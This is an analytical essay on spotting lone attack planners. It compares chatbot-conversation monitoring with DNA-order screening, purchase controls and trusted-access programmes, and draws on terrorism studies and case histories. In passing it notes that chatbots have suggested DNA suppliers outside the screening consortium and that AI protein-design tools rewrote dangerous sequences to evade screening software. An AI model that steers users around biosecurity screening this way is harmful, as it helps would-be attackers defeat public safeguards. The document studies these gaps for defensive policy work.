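A system that judges new text would make errors that Apple's design avoided. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words, including slang, that the European police agency Europol used to search for messages about drugs and guns. They expected that using such a list on everyone's phones would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. A modern language model would do much better than a word list, but it would still make mistakes on dual-use questions.

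A threshold also works less well with a classifier. Apple could require 30 matches because people who collect child abuse images keep many of them, and because an innocent person's unrelated photos rarely produce several false matches. A classifier, however, repeatedly flags the same innocent people. If it flags 30% of a virologist's messages and she sends 50 a week, she will reach 30 flags in two weeks. A trained planner may ask only five careful questions, too few to reach the threshold even if the classifier flags them all. Lowering the threshold to one would catch him if any of his questions were flagged, but it would remove the protection the threshold gives innocent users.

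Reviewing possible AI misuse is also harder. A reviewer can confirm what a picture shows by looking at it, but has to infer why someone asked how a virus spreads.

An AI company could still use a threshold like Apple's. Software in a secure enclave could encrypt each flagged exchange and release the key only after several flags, so that one mistaken flag would not expose a user's text to staff. This would be better at catching a novice who needs help for months than a planner who needs it once. The company could also split the key into shares and give the most alarming flags more of them, so that a single request for a nerve agent recipe would let staff read the flagged text immediately. But it would then rely on the classifier's judgement of one message, without the requirement for several matches that made Apple's error rate so low.

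Scanning on the user's device would add little for an ordinary chatbot, since the company's servers have to process the text anyway. It would also be unreliable for open-weight models on private machines, because a person who controls the machine can remove the scanner, and someone planning an attack has a strong reason to do so.

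## How past plotters were found

The argument about isolated actors assumes that someone who plans alone gives nobody a chance to notice. Researchers have tested this assumption on past terrorism cases. They use "leakage" to mean anything an attacker reveals about his views or plans to another person, deliberately or by accident. Most of the cases involved guns and bombs, and most came before chatbots.

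### The first clue

Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011), in *Building on Clues*, a study first published in 2010, collected 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. They included only plots meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to vital infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18 of them, and the other 68 failed before that point. For those 68, the team identified the clue that first made someone suspect terrorism:

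| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| A report of a specific plot | 29 |
| A link to known or suspected terrorists | 17 |
| An investigation into another crime | 12 |
| A report of suspicious activity | 10 |

Of the 29 reports of a specific plot, 12 were tips from the public. Another 12 came from undercover agents or informants whom the plotters had tried to recruit. Only three came from monitoring the internet. Linking scattered records triggered a full investigation in three of the 68 cases.

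In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) similarly argues that analysts rarely stop a plot by piecing together subtle clues. Most plots fail because the authorities obtain precise information about a specific plan, usually through local and domestic work. Both studies depend largely on what governments have made public, and Strom and colleagues warn that their figures probably understate the role of intelligence agencies.

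Lone plotters planned 35 of the 86 plots. Nearly 30% of these reached execution, compared with 16% of group plots. Lone plotters were therefore harder to stop, as the critic would expect, but most of their known plots still failed.

Strom and colleagues also found missed warnings in seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead. Before the 2009 shootings at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, the FBI had screened emails between the gunman, an army officer, and a radical cleric. It decided that the emails were research for a paper he was writing, and did not investigate further or alert the army. Reading private messages had brought him to the FBI's attention, but the messages, like the work of Anthropic's banned biologists, had a plausible innocent explanation.

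### What bulk telephone records added

After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. Two reviews in January 2014 examined whether the collection had helped stop terrorism.

New America, a policy institute in Washington, examined 225 terrorism cases since the September 11 attacks. According to SC Magazine, the telephone records collected by the NSA played a notable part in 1.8% of them, or about four cases. NSA surveillance of any kind prompted the investigation in 7.5%, or about 17. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*, most of the others began with informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations. President Obama had said that the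 surveillance averted at least 50 threats.

A review on the national security site Lawfare called the New America report "fatally flawed". One clear weakness is that the report's cases involved people who had been charged, so it could miss plots that an agency disrupted without a prosecution.

The second review, by a federal watchdog called the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, is harder to dismiss on those grounds because the board received classified briefings. It found no case in which the telephone programme had directly contributed to discovering a previously unknown plot, and recommended closing the programme. Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote dissents, according to FreeGovInfo, a site that tracks government publications.

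These findings are good evidence against collecting everyone's contacts to find terrorists, but they provide little evidence about whether reading people's messages would work. Call records show who contacts whom, and an isolated actor has few contacts. The findings therefore don't support the broader claim, sometimes made by defenders of privacy, that mass surveillance fails. Later in 2014 the Board took a much more favourable view of a programme that collected the content of foreigners' messages. But that programme began with chosen targets, so its success doesn't show that reading everyone's messages would expose someone the authorities didn't already know about.

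### How often lone actors talk

The best-known study of leakage, by Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79% of cases, other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58%, somebody knew details of the preparations.

Ellis and Pantucci (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, found that 46% of 120 lone actors in Europe had leaked either extreme views or an intention to act. This is lower than Gill and colleagues' 64%, although the definition is broader and should have produced a higher figure if the cases and sources were alike. Ellis and Pantucci relied on public reports, which often lacked detail, and they warn that journalists ask about some things more than others. Some of the other 54% may have told people who never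 spoke to a reporter.

Whom the attackers told varied with their ideology. Religiously inspired attackers directed 45% of their leakage to friends and family. For right-wing attackers, 18% went to friends and family and 41% occurred online. Excluding people identified during or just after an attack, intelligence work led to 88% of interventions in the religious cases, while chance played a part in 40% of those in the right-wing cases. Some right-wing plotters were discovered because they had accidentally set off their own explosives.

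Among 31 people convicted in the United States of plotting alone in the name of Islamic State, or of helping others to attack, general support for the group usually appeared in writing and online. They more often revealed their intentions and the details of their plans in speech, to people they took for allies. Anyone monitoring their messages would have seen plenty of sympathy for terrorism but less of the planning.

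Leakage is also much more common than detection. For a remark to expose a plot, a friend has to take it seriously and be willing to call the police. According to Ellis and Pantucci, the people closest to a potential extremist are often reluctant to intervene. Many such remarks are also not followed by violence. In *The Base Rate Study*, a survey of 2,108 ordinary people, 22.6% knew of someone else's extremist ideology and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. In a country with 50 million adults, 7.8% would be nearly four million witnesses.

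Friends and relatives may know things that aren't in the text a reviewer at an AI company reads, such as that the person has recently bought weapons or stopped seeing anyone. A good second stage of screening needs new evidence of this kind.

All these percentages leave out anyone who told nobody and either gave up or is still planning. Completed attacks are less affected, because even a very secretive attacker enters the record once he attacks. In the American data, 11 of the 18 completed attacks had no publicly reported clue that could have stopped them. This supports the critic more than the leakage figures do, though some clues may never have become public.

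*What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* uses unpublished British records to avoid part of this problem. It found that the vast majority of lone actors had shown signs of a grievance, a growing intention to act, an effort to gain the necessary skills, and planning. But these records also cover only people who were arrested or carried out attacks. They show that lone actors did things somebody might have noticed, but not that anybody noticed them.

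### Aum Shinrikyo

Only seven of the 86 American plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That is far too few for useful percentages, so the best evidence comes from individual cases.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. It was the deadliest chemical attack by a non-state group in recent decades. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, along with its own laboratories and companies that bought chemicals and equipment.

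Outsiders had noticed signs of danger for years:

- In 1989, a lawyer representing families opposed to the sect disappeared with his wife and baby son. One of the sect's badges was in their flat.
- In 1993, people living near the sect's building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Members had been spraying anthrax bacteria from the roof, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain, and scientists identified it only years later.
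- In June 1994, the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against it. Eight people died, one of them years later. The police first suspected a local man whose own wife had been poisoned.
- The following month, residents near the sect's rural compound complained of fumes. A police laboratory later found a by-product of sarin in the soil, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995.

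The police were preparing to raid the sect when it attacked the subway. Its leaders had learned that a raid was coming and hoped to disrupt it.

Reading private messages would probably have helped before the Matsumoto attack, because dozens of people were working on the weapons and their orders and instructions would have revealed far more than a bad smell. But by the end of 1994 the police had chemical evidence from the ground outside the compound, which was stronger than most messages could have been. They moved slowly because several regional forces held different pieces of the case, the sect had legal protection as a religious organisation, and Japanese law did not yet ban the manufacture of sarin, none of which reading messages would have changed.

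The case is a poor guide to people who act alone, because a large organisation leaves a trail of complaints, purchases and defectors that one person does not. But it shows that even a conspicuous weapons programme can survive for years if nobody acts on the warnings.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist before concluding that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council found that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

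If the FBI was right, Ivins is the closest real example of the isolated planner with technical training. Even if chatbots had existed then, his questions to one might have revealed little. He had worked with anthrax for decades and had authorised access to it, so he had little need to ask anyone for instructions.

Another signal was the unusually long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night before the letters were posted. In emails to a former colleague he had described paranoid and delusional thoughts, and between the two mailings he wrote that Osama bin Laden's followers had anthrax and sarin. Anyone who read these emails would have seen that he was unwell, but many unwell people write similar things and harm nobody. The remark about anthrax would also have been hard to recognize as a warning sign, since an anthrax researcher might well write about an anthrax threat two weeks after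 September 11.

His medical history and laboratory entry records were more useful evidence than his correspondence. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found enough in his medical history to disqualify him from access to dangerous pathogens, and the entry records showed his night-time visits. His employer could have checked both without reading anyone's email, although vetting offers little protection once it has cleared the wrong person.

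The two cases suggest that private text is most valuable when several people must coordinate or someone must learn what to do. According to the FBI, Ivins did not need to do either. Neither case involved a self-taught planner without laboratory access, who would have more to ask.

### Attackers who used chatbots

The older studies may be a poor guide to present-day plotters, because a chatbot can now replace a friend who listens or a supplier who gives advice. If plotters confide in a chatbot instead of other people, relatives and informants will hear less and AI companies will hear more. Monitoring would then become more valuable as the traditional sources of warnings weakened. The evidence for this hypothesis is mostly individual cases.

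In its notice of *Between 988 and 911*, a report on violent planning with chatbots, the Social Science Research Council says that AI systems may encounter private signs of such planning before anyone has made a public threat. Varga (2026) argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that the usual methods of finding extremists, including reports from human sources, may no longer be enough.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least 11 extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. This count doesn't show whether the plotters told other people less than they would have before generative AI was available.

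The strongest support comes from the case of the student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, who has pleaded not guilty. According to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), he sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the year before the attack. In dozens of conversations he revealed that he was lonely, suicidal and preoccupied with extremist violence. A troubled person might once have told a friend many of these things.

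His questions became far more specific on the last morning. Over nearly three hours he asked eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings, then asked when the student union was busiest. The shooting began about three minutes after his final message. OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix, a news site, that it identified his account after learning of the attack, according to WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026).

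A monitor could have linked many messages from a year of conversations, but many lonely and suicidal people write similar messages without planning to hurt anyone. The final questions were much clearer evidence but left only hours to act. Software might have caught them in time, though someone would still have had to decide quickly whether to call the police.

Other attackers seem to have used a chatbot more as a reference book. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and the laws restricting them, according to MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. Questions like these replace a manual or a knowledgeable acquaintance, and they may show technical interest but no grievance or stated intention.

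There is also some evidence that chatbots don't replace human listeners. The Tumbler Ridge attacker described violence to ChatGPT, but she had also signalled a desire to harm herself and others on social media, according to an earlier Mother Jones article (2026).

The known cases may also exaggerate how much attackers tell chatbots. Investigators can recover a chat log word for word, while a friend may forget a conversation or be ashamed to admit it. A fairer test would compare the share of attackers who told another person about their plans before chatbots became common with the share who did so afterward, using the same sources for both periods. If attackers now confide in chatbots instead of people, that share should have fallen, most of all among heavy chatbot users.

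Even if it has fallen, how much that helps monitoring would depend on what the planner wants from the model. Someone who treats the model as a confidant may state his intention, but a biologist who needs a technical answer has no reason to explain why.

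## Screening DNA orders and dangerous purchases

A biologist who plans to make a weapon but tells a chatbot nothing about it still has to obtain a pathogen. To build a virus from its published genetic sequence, he needs DNA, which most laboratories order online from specialist companies. Many innocent people order DNA, but hardly any order pieces of a virus such as smallpox, so those orders are a chokepoint, a step that a weapon-maker must take and that rarely involves anyone else.

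IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) explains that staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic virus needs synthetic DNA, and the order shows what the customer wants made.

### How a supplier checks an order

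DNA is a string of four chemical units called bases, so a computer can treat an order as text. A supplier that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. Software cuts the ordered sequence into short overlapping fragments and compares them with a list taken from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If something matches, an expert judges whether the match is meaningful, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives.
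3. The supplier checks the customer's identity, institution and intended use.
4. It fills the order or refuses it, and may report the customer to the authorities.

The minimum length matters because short fragments match by chance. There are about a million possible sequences of ten bases, so a random one has roughly a 3% chance of appearing somewhere in a viral genome of 30,000 bases. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 30 bases, so chance matches practically disappear. A lower minimum leaves less unchecked, but the list must be edited more carefully.

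Checking the customer costs more than checking the sequence, which free software can do. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from ASPR in the US health department, recommends that anyone who passes on a dangerous sequence after delivery also verify the recipient and keep a record.

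### How SecureDNA hides the order

A DNA order can be a trade secret, and the list of hazards it is screened against may also need to stay secret, since new entries might suggest ideas for misuse. SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in 2022, compares the order with the list without revealing either to the other side. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes the design.

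Replacing each fragment with an ordinary hash would not be enough, because someone could hash every likely fragment and look for the same results. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key k, which neither the supplier nor the database has. For a fragment w, let H(w) be a point on an elliptic curve, as in Apple's protocol. The check works like this:

1. The supplier picks a random number β and sends βH(w) to the servers that hold the key.
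2. They multiply it by k and return kβH(w). To them the point looks random, so they learn nothing about w.
3. The supplier removes β, which leaves kH(w), and sends that to the database.
4. The database stores kH(x) for every dangerous fragment x and looks for an identical value.

The key servers limit how many requests they answer, so nobody can use them to test every possible fragment. Each server holds only a share of the key, as in Apple's threshold scheme. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five servers can do the calculation together. If an order contains no match, the database's operator learns its length and possibly whether it shares fragments with other orders. If there is a match, the operator learns which entries matched.

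Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41% of them, or about 600. Many of these were variants of one gene for the same customer, so the team estimates that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

No random false alarms were found, because every refused sequence came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. But this doesn't show whether any customers intended harm, and presumably almost all of them were legitimate scientists. According to IFP, no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The precision of DNA screening, in the sense used for chatbot monitors, may therefore be zero so far.

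This matters less than it would for a chatbot, because there are few refusals and an innocent customer can resolve one with evidence from outside the order. Someone who works with a dangerous virus should already have permission from a biosafety officer. SecureDNA lets the officer sign a digital exemption for particular pathogens, which the scientist submits with the order. Each use notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. An insider like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters might well hold an exemption, but using it would alert them.

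The evidence on sensitivity is thinner. Baum and colleagues checked that the system recognised species on official control lists, but they were testing their own system, and known species are easier to recognise. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, by an independent team (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), reported a weakness in how the system's computers identified one another. The team did not break the cryptography, and the developers fixed the weakness.

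SecureDNA hides orders from the screening service, but the supplier still has to read the sequence to make it. The service can detect a single dangerous order from a single customer without anyone there reading any customer's sequences. Differential privacy's limit on finding individuals doesn't apply, because SecureDNA gives a matching order no protection. Its list of dangerous sequences leaves out fragments that also occur in harmless genes, so one match can be enough to refuse an order, whereas Apple's system needed about 30 matches.

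### Where screening fails

The largest known gap is that some companies don't screen orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened voluntarily since 2009. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that they hold about 80% of the market and infers that roughly one order in five goes unchecked. But to someone looking for a careless supplier, the number of companies matters more than their sales, and IFP counts about 200 that sell gene-length DNA.

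Some companies that screen orders do it badly. IFP cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though critics disputed its methods. IFP adds that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion, but outsiders can't check them.

How well screening works depends on how many suppliers do it and what happens after they refuse an order. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, their checks catch 90% of dangerous orders, and the customer can't tell who screens. Each dangerous order then has a 28% chance of success. If a refusal has no consequences, he can keep trying until he succeeds. If each refusal has a 50% chance of stopping him for good, because police visit or he loses his nerve, his overall chance of success is about 44%. If only 10% of suppliers screened, his overall chance would be at least 91%, whatever happened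 after a refusal.

Sentinel Bio commissioned a more detailed model along these lines and found that screening does almost nothing at low coverage but improves rapidly once coverage exceeds 50% or 60%. The model's inputs are guesses, since nobody has data on attackers ordering DNA.

A 2025 study in *Science* found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite dangerous sequences so that screening software no longer recognised them. Developers then patched the software, according to IFP, and a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way did not reliably keep working in laboratory tests. IFP concluded in June that this was not yet the most pressing problem. By November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, thought that many screening methods might be inadequate against newer AI systems without further patches. They also no longer considered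 checking only gene-length orders sufficient, because laboratories have become better at using shorter pieces. Baum and colleagues expect protein design to erode screening gradually, so lists of known hazards may provide protection for years, but not permanently.

Benchtop synthesizers let customers print DNA in their own laboratories without ordering it from a supplier. Few laboratories have one today, but the machines are improving. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography could enforce screening even on a machine with no internet connection. SecureDNA's software can run on a $50 computer inside the device. Screening inside the machine would protect privacy better than mail order because no outside company would see the sequence, but the manufacturer would have to build in the check and prevent the owner from removing it. IFP knows of nobody working full-time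 on securing these machines.

### The law in December 2026

The United States replaced its screening rules on November 5. Under the old framework, from 2024, scientists with federal grants had to buy from companies that screened, but the companies vouched for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027:

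- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 bases or more, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening in practice.
- Screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
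- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of *Science*'s reporting, the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use.

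The policy's most serious gap for catching an isolated actor is that it doesn't cover people who spend their own money. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers doesn't have to screen anyone. A bill that would close this gap, S. 3741, has been before the Senate since January. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would have the Commerce Department require every gene supplier to screen orders and customers. NTI hopes that Congress will merge it with a similar House bill and pass the combined bill early in the session that opens in January 2027.

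Many suppliers want to be regulated, because a competitor that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, makes this case in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Leading figures in AI, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also support regulation. In GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, they ask legislators to cover equipment as well as orders. AI companies stand to gain from a rule for DNA suppliers because it puts part of the burden of preventing AI-assisted attacks on another industry.

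Neither the EU nor Britain had put a screening mandate into effect by June, when IFP reviewed the field. The EU's proposed Biotech Act, which mostly loosens regulation, includes screening as a security measure, and the British government had named compulsory screening a priority. American rules may affect some European companies before any European mandate does. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening further than diplomacy would.

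### Explosives ingredients and laboratory equipment

The EU has more experience with ingredients for explosives, many of which have ordinary uses in gardens, swimming pools and hairdressing. Regulation 2019/1148, in force since 2021, bars the public from buying the most dangerous ones above set concentrations without a licence. Shops and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours, even if the sale wasn't completed. The regulation's warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the product is for, wants an unusual amount or refuses to show identification.

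The list here covers chemicals, and the seller has to judge the buyer. A shop assistant can notice hesitation that no database would record, but may also report people for seeming foreign or odd. The buyer gives up some privacy, but only about that one purchase.

Purchase records have exposed real plotters, though not always in time. In late 2010, an international customs project gave Norway's security service the names of about 40 customers of a Polish chemical supplier. One was Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people the following July. One attacker in about 40 names is far better precision than monitoring conversations could be expected to achieve, but the service did not follow up in time. A public commission later found that the service could have become aware of him before the attack, but did not conclude that it could and should have prevented the attack. In 2018, German police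 arrested a man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin, reportedly after American intelligence noticed his online order of more than 3,000 castor seeds, far more than a gardener would buy.

Some researchers want to control laboratory equipment as well. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes federal licences for sensitive machines, with buyer checks, approval before purchase, owner registration and tracking of later transfers. A licence would probably deter an amateur with no laboratory. But buying a machine reveals much less about the buyer's purpose than ordering part of a virus, and nearly all buyers would be ordinary laboratories. Licensing makes most sense for equipment that can bypass another check, such as benchtop synthesizers.

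The table compares these controls with monitoring of conversations. The figure for chatbots uses the earlier assumption of 60 billion messages a week.

| | Chatbot conversations | DNA orders | Explosives ingredients | Equipment licences (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events a year | About 3 trillion messages | Under 36,500 initial refusals; total orders unknown | Ordinary retail sales; total unknown | Unknown, but far fewer |
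| How many are innocent | Nearly all | Nearly all; no known weapon | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Is there a list? | No | Yes, but weak on new designs | Yes, for chemicals; the seller judges the buyer | Regulators would have to write one |
| What is exposed | Anything a person writes | Identity and order, to the supplier | Identity and purpose of one purchase | Ownership and later transfers |
| How someone could avoid it | Careful wording or an unmonitored model | A supplier that doesn't screen, or a source other than synthesis | A seller who doesn't check | Unregistered or improvised equipment |

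### Whether a chokepoint makes reading conversations unnecessary

Screening DNA orders has large advantages over reading conversations when the threat is an engineered virus. A planner whose questions read like a student's can't use coursework to explain an order for DNA that no course requires. Software can check every order and send the few it rejects to people, who can telephone a biosafety officer instead of relying on the text alone.

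A DNA purchase comes early in the work of making a virus, though critics object that by then the planner may have learned everything he wanted from the model. Someone who receives the DNA still has to turn it into a virus, and few novices in the eight-week laboratory trial managed comparable work, with or without AI. Waiting for a purchase also yields better evidence. An order for a dangerous sequence from someone without a laboratory is a concrete step that police can investigate, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to guess whether a teenager's violent scenarios meant anything.

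Lateness is a bigger problem if the supplier refuses the order without reporting it, because the planner keeps his knowledge and can try elsewhere. The new American duty to report flagged orders deals with this where it applies. Suppliers would have to share information to spot a pattern across their orders. The Belfer Center proposes a central system for this, but it would bring back the privacy problem that SecureDNA was built to avoid. Baum and colleagues suggest a compromise in which suppliers store only hashed orders and trusted parties release the keys after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace the source, but the records would not help prevent the first attack.

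The objection about natural sources is harder to answer. Anthrax lives in soil and ricin comes from a plant. Neither Aum Shinrikyo nor the sender of the anthrax letters needed synthetic DNA, and nerve agents contain no DNA. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter an organism in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. IFP accepts that live pathogens are a comparably important chokepoint, because modifying an existing pathogen is much easier than building one.

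Sellers can check those purchases too, though they can't check what someone collects from the wild. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from an American culture collection. When he called to complain about the delay, its staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities. Congress tightened the rules on transferring dangerous pathogens the next year.

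DNA screening matters most for viruses that can no longer be found in nature. Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that natural smallpox survives only at two high-security sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, while its genome is freely available online. Scientists rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA in 2017. Anthrax and ricin can kill many people, but they don't spread from person to person as smallpox does. Screening therefore covers some of the worst possible attacks better than it covers the ones people have attempted.

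AI companies can also look for requests to get round DNA screening. Baum and colleagues warn that chatbots have suggested ordering DNA from companies outside the consortium, which could help someone avoid the most careful suppliers. A classifier can detect requests to get round screening much more precisely than it can detect bad intentions, since few people besides biosecurity specialists have an innocent reason to ask. An AI company could block these requests without a human reading them, which would protect the supplier's check. For natural pathogens and chemical weapons, the company would still have to judge questions that students and farmers also ask.

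## Checking who the user is instead of what everyone writes

A DNA supplier can ask for a biosafety officer's approval before it makes part of a dangerous virus. AI companies have begun to use a similar check, called trusted access, for some of their models' abilities. A company blocks a hazardous capability by default and opens it only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

This makes the software's task easier. A monitor that looks for weapon planners has to infer why someone is asking about a virus, which is unreliable because the same question can serve legitimate research or weapons work. A gate only has to detect that the question is about advanced virology. It can then refuse both planners and honest students, while scientists who need the answer show that they do with evidence from outside the conversation.

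Anthropic was already making such exceptions in May 2025. It manually checked whether some users were legitimate organisations, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. Those that passed could use models without its classifiers restricting the output.

### Who gets in

One of OpenAI's two life sciences programmes lets organisations use its ordinary models for biology. The September 2026 terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must also declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

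The other programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that when the model launched in April, access required work on improving human health, legitimate research, and strong security and governance. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

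Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and provides Mythos only through trusted access. In November it did the same with the next version, releasing Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved partners. *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development. A biologist therefore has to use the less capable Opus models or get into a life-sciences programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. The first participants had enrolled by August. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, describes the programme as invitation-only.

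The companies' cybersecurity programmes are larger and show in more detail how vetting works. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Up to 75 |
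| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide these cases within two days. Organisations that want Red Team Access must supply proof of their work, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report, and attest that they run background checks. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. None of the tiers loosens the safeguards on biology.

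PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The trade site SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Even after approval, members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme must accept data retention and, by default, human review of automated flags. But organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work, so some users of the most dangerous tools may leave no record with Anthropic. OpenAI may limit its most permissive cyber models where it can't see how customers use them, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

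### A shorter queue

Suppose a company gives 5,000 vetted users access to its hazardous biology capabilities and watches them with the monitor from the earlier calculations, which has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor would flag about five innocent users a week. If one of the 5,000 was a misuser, it would probably flag that person too, and about one flag in six would be correct, compared with one in 12,000 among the general public.

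The improvement in precision depends on that assumed misuser. If vetted users were no more likely than anyone else to be planning an attack, precision would still be about one in 12,000, and the only gain would be a shorter queue. That would still be very useful, because reviewers can investigate five people properly, for example by calling their institutions, which no company can do for 1.2 million.

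The company could even set the monitor to flag users far more readily, which should help catch someone who disguises his questions. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag 250 innocent users a week. Professional users write a lot, so a reviewer might need an hour for each instead of the five minutes assumed earlier. Six or seven full-time reviewers could still review them all.

These users have also agreed to the monitoring. A laboratory that needs the best model to keep up with its rivals may feel that it has little choice, but it has at least accepted explicit terms for a professional account, which a member of the public asking a chatbot about an illness has not done.

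For everyone else, the company only needs to block the requests its classifier flags. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.1% of the public each week, 1.2 million people don't get an answer, but nobody has to read their conversations or decide whether they are dangerous.

### The block still reads everyone's requests

A gate has to examine every request to determine which ones to refuse. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all Fable traffic, including traffic from customers with zero data retention. Trusted access therefore replaces human review of the public's conversations, but software still reads them. Anyone who objects to software reading private messages will also object to trusted access.

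A company could avoid reading the requests only if its public model lacked the capability altogether. Axios notes that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used in training, and leaving such data out might remove part of the capability. A separate specialist model such as GPT-Rosalind is not enough by itself, because OpenAI's ordinary models are capable enough in biology to need their own access programme.

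The gate's effectiveness also depends on its classifier and on the model that handles declined requests. When Fable 5.1 declines a biology request, the system can pass it automatically to Opus 5, according to IntuitionLabs. This spares students a refusal, but Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus grant application. An August update cut the number of biology requests passed down this way by roughly 85%. That is an improvement if the earlier blocks were mostly mistakes, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of the requests that now get through are harmless.

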